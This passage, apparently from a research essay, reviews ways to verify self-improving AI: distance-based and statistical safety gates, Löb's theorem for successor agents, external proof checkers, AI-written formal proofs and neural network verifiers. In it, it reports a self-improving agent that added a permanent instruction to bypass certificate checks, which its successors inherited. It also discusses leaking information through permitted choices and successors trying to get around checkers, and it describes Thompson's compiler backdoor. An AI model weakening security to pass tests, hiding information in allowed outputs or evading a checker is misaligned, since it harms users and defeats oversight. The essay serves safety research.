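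*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a gate that accepts a change only if it stays within a provably safe distance of a system that has already passed a safety test. In one example, a simulated robot with 240 parameters has to avoid three obstacles. If the robot's path keeps a safety margin of 0.326, and moving the parameters by a distance *d* shifts the path by at most 44.57*d*, then any move shorter than 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073, is safe. The gate only has to measure a distance, which takes 0.01 milliseconds, while a full simulation takes 410 milliseconds. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

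Those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones Scrivens made to the classifiers. If they had been as large, the verifier would have accepted fewer than one in a million. The figure of 44.57 was also an estimate from samples, with a safety factor. When he calculated a provable bound for another controller of the same size, the safe distance was about a twelfth of the estimated one.

To go beyond the first safe region, the system runs the full safety test at a new point and draws a new region around it. Over ten successive regions, the robot's performance improved by about 10%. In a similar experiment with a robot arm and obstacles, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. The distance check guarantees safety only if the bound behind it is correct.

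### Ten prompts, then fifty

Scrivens's largest experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. He trained about 1.26 million added parameters for 200 steps. The distance check accepted 158 steps, and the model passed a fuller test of ten adversarial prompts on each of the other 42. By the end, the parameters had moved 234 times the radius of a single safe region.

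Scrivens then repeated the experiment with 50 prompts. The distance check accepted 151 steps, and the fuller test rejected 20 of the remaining 49. The final model scored 0.98, equivalent to one failure in 50 prompts, which he lists as not safe.

The verifier therefore checked how far the parameters had moved from a version that passed a short test. Scrivens acknowledges that the experiment validates the mechanism but not the adequacy of the safety test, and that the guarantee depends on estimated constants. But the second run casts doubt on the mechanism too. If the starting model passed all 50 prompts and the gate accepted only safe changes, the final model should also have passed them.

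There may be a more basic problem. The method needs a constant that limits how much a small change in the parameters can affect the safety margin. The margin in this experiment appears to be the share of prompts that the model passes, which jumps whenever an answer changes from a pass to a failure, and no such constant exists for a quantity that jumps.

### Statistics in place of proof

Wu and colleagues keep the Gödel machine's requirement that a change be justified before the system adopts it, but replace the proof with a statistical test. The system compares a candidate with the current version on fresh examples and adopts it only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough. Over the system's whole life, the probability of accepting even one change that isn't an improvement stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

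To achieve this, the system allows each test a smaller chance of error than the one before. With a limit of 5%, the *k*th test may have an error probability of

α<sub>k</sub> = 0.05 / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

The allowance is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. As with proofs, the total risk doesn't grow with the number of changes.

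The system can't change the evaluator, control access to the test data or alter the record of how much allowance it has used. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to these protected parts. The original Gödel machine, by contrast, could rewrite its own proof searcher.

In Wu and colleagues' main demonstration, the system trained an image classifier and proposed two updates. The first raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 randomly drawn test images. The new version alone was right on 3,941 draws and the old version alone on 954, so the gate accepted the update. The second update had looked slightly better during development, but on new draws it alone was right 401 times, and the version it would have replaced alone was right 405 times, so the gate rejected it. Wu and colleagues present this as a demonstration that the procedure can run, since two updates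 can't show how often it errs over a long period.

In 2,000 simulations on a smaller numerical problem with known answers, the system accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of runs when it relied on a quick screening test. The statistical gate accepted no harmful changes but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that allowed a 5% error probability in every test also accepted none, with fewer comparisons than the statistical gate, so this experiment doesn't show an advantage from the lifetime limit. The revised preprint no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements, because the reported bounds don't support them.

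Stricter tests need more evidence. If the true gain is μ, one of the tests in the preprint will detect it with probability at least 1 − β when the number of comparisons is greater than

(2/μ<sup>2</sup>) × (√ln(1/α<sub>k</sub>) + √ln(1/β))<sup>2</sup>.

About 240,000 comparisons are enough to give the first test a 90% chance of detecting a gain of one percentage point, and about 630,000 are enough for the thousandth. If a generation lasts a week, the thousandth test needs about one comparison a second, which is easy if scoring is automatic but not if each comparison needs a long experiment. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many comparisons.

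This is a problem for open-ended improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected number of accepted changes is finite if the amount of evidence per test has a fixed limit, so improvement eventually stops, as it does with Scrivens's classifiers. The theorem gives no useful estimate of when improvement will stop, and developers may avoid the problem by collecting more evidence for each new test.

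A more important limitation for safety is that the test measures average performance on a declared task. Wu and colleagues say it doesn't bound catastrophic losses. A successor that improves on 999 tasks in a thousand and does something disastrous on the remaining one can pass unless the score gives that disaster enough weight. The guarantee also assumes that the evaluation still fits the system.

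### Testing alone

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in a 2025 preprint, tests changes to its own code instead of proving them useful. Wu and colleagues describe it as using the results to guide its search through possible changes. Testing avoids the delay of finding proofs, but it resembles the evolutionary programming that Yudkowsky ruled out.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how a bad change can survive this kind of selection. It used Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can modify both a working agent and its own improvement procedure. Roesner and Kohno added tasks involving self-signed security certificates to the system's benchmark. Software normally rejects these certificates because no independent party has vouched for them. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to bypass certificate checks.

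Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks. They kept doing so even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. If the specification had required certificate checks, accepting only changes proven to meet it could have kept the instruction out. But someone would have had to add that requirement before the instruction appeared.

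## Carrying a guarantee from one generation to the next

The instruction to bypass certificate checks survived because each successor inherited it from its predecessor. A guarantee can survive in a similar way if every generation has to reproduce it. This already works for compilers, the programs that translate readable source code into machine code.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler is a program, so it can translate its own source code. If it has become better at optimising, the new compiler runs faster or uses less memory. Programmers have improved compilers this way for decades, so this is a modest, well-understood case of recursive self-improvement.

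A compiler's specification is unusually clear. The machine code must give the same outputs as the source program for the same inputs. Suppose developers have proved that the compiler now running, *c*<sub>0</sub>, meets this specification, and that the source code *s* describes a compiler that also meets it. Let *c*<sub>1</sub> be the machine code that *c*<sub>0</sub> produces from *s*. Since *c*<sub>0</sub> preserves behaviour, *c*<sub>1</sub> behaves as *s* describes, so it is also a correct compiler. The same argument shows that *c*<sub>2</sub>, produced by *c*<sub>1</sub>, is correct, and by induction so is every later version.

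If the source code never changes, one proof about *s* covers the whole chain, but improvement soon stops. *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> both behave as *s* describes, so they translate *s* into the same machine code, which makes *c*<sub>3</sub> identical to *c*<sub>2</sub>. To keep improving, the compiler needs either new source code, which requires a new proof, or a way to search many possible translations and cover more of them as it gets faster, and the specification stays the same in both cases.

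The verified compiler CakeML can compile itself. Its developers ran it on its own source code inside a theorem prover, so their proof covers the resulting machine code as well as the source. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, can't compile itself because it compiles C but is written in another language.

That extra step protects against a trick that Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. An attacker changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler recognises the login program and adds a secret password to it. A further change makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. The attacker compiles this version, installs it everywhere, and then removes both changes from the source. Anyone who reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong, but the installed compiler will put the backdoor into every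 new copy of both.

In this case *s* is fine but *c*<sub>0</sub> is not, so the induction cannot start. The same could happen with an AI that builds its successors. If the system that turns a successor's design into a working program is untrustworthy, a proof about the design gives little assurance unless someone also checks the finished program.

### What the specification leaves open

The induction preserves only what the specification covers. A compiler can usually choose among many correct translations, and its choice can carry information. Suppose an email server's specification requires it to show an employee all his messages, in any order. Ten messages can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so each list could reveal about 22 bits of his boss's inbox. Similarly, a compiler that serves several companies could leak one customer's source code through its choice among correct translations of another's.

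Requiring one particular translation would prevent this, but it would also rule out new optimisations. A compromise is to let the system choose once from a list of fixed behaviours, each of them safe, though that list is difficult to write. With a thousand behaviours on the list, the choice reveals at most about 10 bits, and after that the system's behaviour is predictable.

Programs also leak information through side channels, such as running time. If the employee's list arrives later when his boss has more mail, he can learn something about that mail from the delay, even though the list is the same. Even if the total time is constant, another program on the same machine may be able to detect when the server uses memory. Researchers have proved that some compilers don't introduce timing leaks, but only after adding timing to the specification. Leaving such properties out of the specification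 matters more for a self-improving system, because each generation looks for gains wherever the specification allows them.

### When the successor has to use its own judgement

The compiler's proof covers every possible translation in advance. Such a proof is much harder for an agent that will meet situations its builder didn't foresee. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), studies how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. They argue that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. It therefore has to rely on general facts, such as that the successor never acts without first proving the action safe.

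*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an odd balance of power between an agent and its successor. The first agent has all the power because it decides what to build, but the successor also has all the power because it is much more intelligent.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that "tile", meaning that each approves the construction of another very like itself, as identical tiles repeat across a floor. Suppose agent 1 takes an action only if it can prove the action safe in a formal theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. It wants to build agent 2, which follows the same rule with the same theory but finds proofs faster. To prove that this is safe, agent 1 would like to argue as follows:

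1. If agent 2 does *b*, then *T* has a proof that *b* is safe.
2. If *T* has a proof that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. So if agent 2 does *b*, then *b* is safe.

Agent 1 can establish line 1 by reading agent 2's code. But if *T* is consistent, agent 1 can't prove line 2 for actions in general, even though it bases all its own actions on proofs in *T*. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

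### Löb's theorem

□*P* means "*T* has a proof of *P*". By Löb's theorem (1955), if *T* proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. So agent 1 can prove line 2 for a particular action only if it could have proved that action safe without agent 2's help.

The proof relies on a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* has a proof of this sentence, then *P*". It also uses three facts about provability:

- (a) If *T* proves *X*, then *T* proves □*X*.
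- (b) *T* proves that if □(*X* → *Y*) and □*X*, then □*Y*.
- (c) *T* proves that if □*X*, then □□*X*.

Now assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. Then *T* also proves each of these lines:

1. *L* ↔ (□*L* → *P*), by the choice of *L*.
2. □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*), from line 1 by (a) and (b).
3. □*L* → (□□*L* → □*P*), from line 2 by (b).
4. □*L* → □□*L*, by (c).
5. □*L* → □*P*, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □*L* → *P*, from line 5 and the assumption.
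7. *L*, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □*L*, from line 7 by (a).
9. *P*, from lines 6 and 8.

If *P* is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent *T* can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Agent 1 can't get around this by adding "whatever I can prove is true" as an axiom. If the axiom refers to the old theory, it doesn't cover agents that use the new one. If it refers to the new theory, that theory is inconsistent, so it proves every statement, including that every action is safe.

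None of this shows that agent 2 is dangerous. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives the example of a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own system. If the assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs in order to act, the machine can't act on the report alone. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. It can't fully trust itself either, because a short proof that a longer proof exists isn't enough for it to act on, and the longer proof may be too long to write out.

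Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to make a bad choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take $5 or $10 and looks for proofs about what each choice yields. Let *P* be the statement that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If the agent finds a proof of *P*, it takes the $5. That makes *P* true, because a claim about what happens if the agent takes the $10 is trivially true when it doesn't. The agent can prove all this, so it can prove that if *P* is provable, then *P* is true (□*P* → *P*). By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P*, and it takes the $5. A Gödel machine also compares switching to new code with not switching, so its designers may have to guard against similar proofs.

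### Three agents and three theories

Agent 1 can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic plus the world model. Adding the axiom "whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true" gives *T*<sub>1</sub>, and adding the same claim about *T*<sub>1</sub> gives *T*<sub>2</sub>. This is enough for a chain of three agents:

| | Acts on proofs in | Can trust all proofs in |
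|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | *T*<sub>2</sub> | *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| Agent 2 | *T*<sub>1</sub> | *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| Agent 3 | *T*<sub>0</sub> | none of the three |

Agent 1 can prove line 2 for agent 2, because *T*<sub>2</sub> includes the claim that *T*<sub>1</sub> is right. Agent 2 can do the same for agent 3. But agent 3 can't approve a successor that acts on proofs in *T*<sub>0</sub>, so the chain ends there. Agent 3 may be much faster and better informed than agent 1, but its logic is weaker.

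A chain of a thousand agents has to start with *T*<sub>999</sub>. The designers can leave the length open by giving the first agent all the theories *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on combined. That agent can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>n</sub> for any *n*. But once it has picked *n*, the chain has at most *n* + 1 agents left.

### Putting off the task forever

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about any endless series of theories in which each proves the next one right. If the theories include ordinary arithmetic, each has only "nonstandard models". This means that its axioms can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers, but only of a system with extra "numbers" that are larger than every ordinary one.

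The name of the theorem comes from a story. A series of agents must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. The first agent considers leaving it to the second. It trusts the second to act only on a proof that somebody will press the button, so it concludes that somebody will and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. The agents have proved that someone presses the button on day *n* for some *n*, but this is false for every ordinary number *n*.

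In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) find the same problem when an agent treats its future versions as ordinary parts of its environment. In their model, naive reasoning can let the agent put off an important task forever. A deadline prevents this, because the version in charge on the last day can't leave the task to a later one.

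Specifications that forbid something are safer in this respect. Suppose a theory proves that the balance in an exact model of the account never goes below zero, but the balance is negative on day 40. The theory can also prove the day 40 result by simple arithmetic, so it is inconsistent. A consistent theory that includes arithmetic therefore can't be wrong about "never" claims of this kind, although it can be wrong about "eventually" claims. But the agent can't use this to approve a successor with the same theory, because it can't prove that the theory is consistent.

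### Ways round, and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a construction called parametric polymorphism, which allows an endless chain of agents with the same theory. In a simplified version, the theory includes an unspecified whole number κ, and the agents act only on proofs that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. An extra axiom lets the agents assume that, if κ is above zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

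Suppose agent 1 knows that the next step is safe and wants agent 2 to take over after it. Agent 2 will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, which agent 1 may trust for κ − 1 steps. Adding the first step gives κ safe steps, which is what agent 1 had to prove. If κ is zero, agent 1 has nothing to prove. Agent 2 can approve agent 3 in the same way, and so on without end. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because nothing in the theory implies that whatever it proves about κ is true of κ itself.

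People outside the system can see that the theory holds for every value of κ and conclude that the chain is safe forever, but the agents can't draw that conclusion themselves. Because κ might be zero, the agents also can't prove that a plan will finish within κ steps if it takes any time. The construction is therefore better for avoiding harm than for getting things done, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded it as only a partial solution.

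Weaver accepts that the machine can't prove that everything it proves is true. His system can instead prove that everything it proves is "assertible", which roughly means that the statement has a perfect justification. The designers program the machine to act when it has proved a statement assertible, even if it hasn't proved the statement itself. Weaver shows that if the original axioms of arithmetic are true, the system never proves a false arithmetic statement or proves that such a statement is assertible.

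The drawback is that the machine can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible. It can prove that the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is false, but it can't prove that the sentence isn't assertible. When it reasons about assertibility, it also has to give up the law that every statement is either true or false. Designers may well accept these limits, since the machine needs permission to act, which they can grant from outside.

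Weaver also proves a limit on reasoning about long chains of successors. An agent may be able to prove that, for every *n*, it can prove that generation *n* is safe, and still be unable to prove that all generations are safe. No consistent system of the usual kind can always get from the first proof to the second, because it could then prove its own consistency.

Another option is to change the logic of belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's proof works for belief and knowledge as well as for provability, as long as the agent can consider self-referential sentences and the counterparts of (a), (b) and (c) hold. The standard logics of knowledge and belief meet these conditions for any agent that can reason about itself. If such a logic also includes the usual axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, the agent knows every statement, including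 false ones.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this. He expects any advanced agent to understand self-reference, and every "normal" modal logic includes counterparts of (a) and (b). The obvious condition to drop is therefore the counterpart of (c), which would let an agent believe something without believing that it believes it. That may be reasonable for a person, but a gate that requires formal proofs can't drop (c). If a statement has a proof in *T*, a program can check that proof, and *T* can prove that the check succeeds, so (c) holds automatically.

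An agent that relies on probabilities avoids the theorem, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility. Under one decision theory it considers, an agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to in advance. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes modifying itself, because it could behave the same way without the modification.

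Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent chooses its entire policy at once and so never has to trust a later self that knows more. They get a similar result for an agent that makes one decision at a time, but they have to assume that its decisions don't undermine one another.

In their example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability *q* that its other choice is red, the expected value of green is 10(1 − *q*) dollars and that of red is 5*q* dollars, so it picks red when *q* is above two-thirds. Such an agent has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption that rules this out "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

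Even the successful results show only that the agent has no positive reason to change itself, so it may be indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and improves those probabilities over time. A logical inductor comes to trust its own future probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, the probability it gives the statement now is at least about 90%. This is close to the trust a self-improving agent needs, but the property holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Even a high probability leaves a small chance of error at each generation, and those chances can add up.

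### A checker outside the chain

The obstacle arises because agent 1 has to endorse everything agent 2 will ever prove. A fixed checker outside the chain removes this requirement. People choose one formal system and one specification at the start. Before installing a successor, each AI system must provide a proof, in that formal system, that the successor meets the specification. The checker then verifies the proof line by line.

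Suppose the specification is that every payment goes through the spending check and that no successor runs without the checker's approval. Agent 2 proposes agent 3, along with a proof that agent 3's code meets both conditions. Neither agent 2 nor the checker has to verify that agent 3 reasons correctly, because even if it reasons badly, its payments still go through the spending check and its own proposed successor still needs a proof.

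People can then use the same induction as for compilers. The first system meets the specification, and the checker accepts only successors that meet it, so every later system does too. This argument still assumes that whatever the checker accepts is true, much as agent 1 did in line 2. But people make this assumption themselves and list it in the trusted base, where they can examine it, so *T* doesn't have to prove it.

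This seems to me the best answer to the Löbian obstacle for any specification people can state in terms of a successor's code, though it gives up several things.

The most important problem is open-ended delegation. Either the proof has to hold whatever the successor decides, as it does for the spending check, or the checker has to approve each action separately. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and needs a minute to find a proof for each would need almost seven days of proving for every day of acting. If the agent could trust its successor's judgement in general, it wouldn't need a separate proof for each action.

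The formal system also stays fixed, so a self-improving AI could become much better at finding proofs but couldn't improve the rules for what counts as one. If a good successor can be proved safe only with stronger axioms, the checker will reject it until people decide they believe those axioms and add them. The specification and the world model stay fixed too, and they may no longer fit a more capable successor.

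Another difficulty is that some proofs are too long to write out. The checker could instead accept a proof that such a proof exists, but Weaver shows that this leaves a gap. A system might prove "either this successor is safe, or there is a proof that it is safe" without proving either half. Either half should be enough on its own, but the checker would still reject the successor. Weaver's notion of assertibility would close the gap but make the checker more complicated.

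The checker limits the agent's actions without changing its goals. Demski and colleagues want agents that aren't motivated to remove their safeguards, whether by modifying themselves or by manipulating people. A successor that passes the check may still try to get around it, so the successor must not be able to tamper with the checker.

### Agents that don't act on proofs

Today's AI systems learn from data and don't need a proof before they act. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Fallenstein and Soares's paper, acknowledges that real-world agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. MIRI hoped that proofs were the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, and that results about them would help with more realistic agents.

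So we shouldn't expect a language model to refuse to build its successor because of the Löbian obstacle. But the positive results don't apply to such a model either. If a system approves its successor based on tests or a general impression, someone still has to explain why its judgement is good enough, and none of these constructions does that.

Some theoretical work considers agents that make mistakes. Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that the ability to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents that are slightly imperfect. Such an agent might choose slightly worse actions than the best ones, or it might be slightly wrong in its goals, its beliefs about its environment, or the rate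 at which it discounts the future.

In their model, each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the value of each later step by another factor of γ. The most it can get is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by ε, its worst-case loss at step *t*, measured from that step on, is

min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is about 0.03 at step 100 and 1.5 at step 500. By step 918 it reaches 100, which is everything. The loss grows because the agent gives less weight to later steps. Losing all 100 units from step 918 onwards lowers its present valuation by less than 0.01, so a mistake of that size could lead it to build a successor that wastes everything from then on. A less patient agent can lose everything sooner, by step 67 if γ is 0.9.

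The worst-case losses from the other three imperfections don't grow over time. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents that choose perfectly but have imperfect knowledge. This is only partly reassuring, because a loss that doesn't grow can still be large. With the same ε and γ, their formula for slightly wrong goals gives a loss of 2 out of 100, but the one for wrong beliefs gives about 99.5, which leaves almost no room for growth. The formulas are accurate only up to a constant factor.

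These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would do this badly. People who can undo a bad change, or a checker that blocks it, could prevent much of the damage. But the checker needs to look far enough ahead. In the example, a checker that required a proof covering only the next 500 steps would let through a successor that wastes everything from step 918 onwards.

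## What can be proved about systems that exist

A checker outside the chain is useful only if someone can supply the proofs it requires. People have written such proofs for some ordinary programs, but it took them years.

### What the first large proofs cost

Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced the seL4 proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The work specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years. In the earlier 600-day example, the first generation lasts 180 days, so finishing that work within it would take about 22 people, assuming they could divide the work perfectly. The seventh generation lasts 21 days and would need about 190.

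CompCert took less work, about 42,000 lines written for the proof assistant Coq and three person-years, according to Xavier Leroy's account from the same year. About three-quarters of the lines were proof, and the rest defined the compiler and the languages it translates between.

Both proofs have held up well. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues fed random programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. After about six years of processor time, they had found no case in which the verified part of CompCert produced wrong code. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

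### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three formally verified research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs.

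Of the 16 bugs found elsewhere, 11 were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

One server relied on each client request arriving in one piece. Networks often split messages, and the server crashed when that happened. The same system let a client hide a second request inside the name of the data it asked for. The server answered both, so each later request from that client got the answer to the one before it. Two of the tool bugs could make the verifier accept an incorrect program.

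All 16 bugs were in the interface between verified and unverified parts, which typically has only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for this interface that detect 13 of them. The proofs held for the parts they covered and left much less code to test. An AI trying to get around a proof would probably also start with the interface.

### AI that writes the proof

Computers can now do much of the work that took Klein's team years, at least on small programs. In "vericoding", a person supplies a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) gave success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar verifier for Rust. Both pass most of the proving to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the AI has to construct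 more of the proof itself.

The figures come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, and they count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. No single model did as well:

| | Best single model | Any of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Rust (Verus) | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

For most tasks, each model had five attempts and saw the error messages after each one. In one task, the AI has to add two binary numbers written as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to be a list of the same kind whose value is the sum of the two inputs. Most tasks require a single function, and a solution is typically under 100 lines.

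People had written some of the specifications for earlier benchmarks. Language models wrote others from ordinary descriptions of programming problems, and translated many from one formal language to another. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In those cases the AI had proved something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

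Proving existing code correct is easier. On DafnyBench, the AI adds the hints a verifier needs to check an existing program. The best result in June 2024 was 68%. About a year later, the best single model reached 89%, and 96% of the programs were solved by at least one model. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) classes this task as local repair rather than generating a verified program from start to finish.

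The high rates in Dafny also come with a larger trusted base. A Dafny user relies on the whole verifier and the solver behind it, while a small kernel checks a Lean proof. Fonseca and colleagues studied three systems, one of which used Dafny. They found two bugs that could make a verifier accept an incorrect program, both in the tools of the system that used Dafny.

### What changed in 2026

Newer models alone haven't made a large difference. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the vericoding benchmark's Lean tasks in May, with the models' reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 24.6%, and the closed American models scored between 0.7 and 4 percentage points higher than their predecessors. The results might have been quite different with reasoning on.

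Better software around the models has helped far more. *WybeCoder* (2026) combined an automatic solver with proofs in Lean and raised the success rate on another benchmark from 15% to 55% on a small computing budget. In October, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported that its agent, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all 100 tasks in a set of software proofs when it ran inside one coding program and 67 to 70 inside another.

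These 100 successes followed the benchmark's own rules. Under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use, the number fell to 96 in the best configuration and 89 in two others. A gate would have to apply the stricter rule, because an AI that is allowed to add its own axioms can prove anything.

Costs are falling too. With the same model, Fable 5, the new agent's listed cost was $350, compared with $2,011 for a rival agent that solved 86 tasks. But in these tasks, people had already written both the code and the statements to be proved about it. *AxDafny* (2026) asks for verified solutions to programming-contest problems, and found these problems still challenging after 15 rounds of correction.

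Larger programs are harder to verify because a change in one file can break a proof in another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 projects built from real software, including blockchain protocols and widely used Python libraries. To solve a project, an agent must write all its functions (17 on average) and prove all its specifications (63 on average). The best agent solved 27 of the 43 projects, and on the hardest ones it proved none of the specifications. Ten projects were not solved by any agent, even when the agents were given working code and had only to write the proofs.

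The agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications and was easier to prove correct. This is sensible if the specifications include everything that matters. In an example from Ye and colleagues, one specification for a bank is that creating an account that doesn't already exist gives it a balance of zero. A program that also set every other account to zero would satisfy this, so the project needs further specifications to rule it out.

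Human reviewers checked every specification in the *Vero* benchmark but missed some errors. To find these, the benchmark accepts formal proofs that a specification can't be met or that the reference code is wrong, and such proofs exposed several errors during its construction. A gate for self-improving AI could use the same rule, which would give a system a legitimate way to show that the gate is at fault when it rejects a change. The rule wouldn't expose a specification that is too weak, because the system can meet it.

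AI has made small proofs much easier to produce, but the benchmarks don't show it producing a verified system on the scale of seL4 from a specification alone. Even if it soon can, people will still have to get the specification right. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proving becomes easier, and wants tools that help people examine them.

### What verifiers prove about a neural network

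All these proofs concern code that a programmer or an AI has written. The abilities of today's AI systems come mostly from their learned weights, which need a different kind of verifier.

A neural network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't. Typically, the set contains one image and all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the condition is that the network gives them all the same label.

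Suppose a network has two neurons and one input, *x*, which is between −1 and 1. The first neuron outputs *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −*x* if *x* is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so adding the upper bounds shows only that the sum is at most 2. That isn't enough, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. The first neuron outputs 0 when *x* is zero or below, and the second outputs 0 when *x* is zero or above. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both cases, which completes the proof.

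The best current tools work in much the same way but use better bounds. The difficulty is the number of splits. One standard test uses small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, each either on or off, so there are up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases, or about 10<sup>90</sup>. Good bounds rule out most of these cases at once, but the number left can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

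*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest comparison of these tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool.

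The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Only 18 problems used it, so the winner's overall score is weak evidence about networks of that size. Another set of problems used transformers, the type of network behind language models. The designers shrank these to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make them easier to verify. The language model in Scrivens's experiment has about 100,000 times as many parameters.

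Size isn't the only limit, because even image classifiers trained to make guarantees easier to prove have them for only some images. In one group of these classifiers, the best network for changes of up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 labelled about 58% of the test images correctly. Its ordinary-width counterpart labelled 57% correctly, but the verifier could guarantee the correct label against all changes within that range for only 35% of the images. For changes of up to 2 steps, a network of the same design was right on 84% and had a guarantee for 66%.

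Eight of the 13 verifiers, including the winner (once), gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to produce a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions might require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Until tools do so, anyone who relies on one has to assume that the whole verifier is correct.

### Why a stable answer isn't a safe goal

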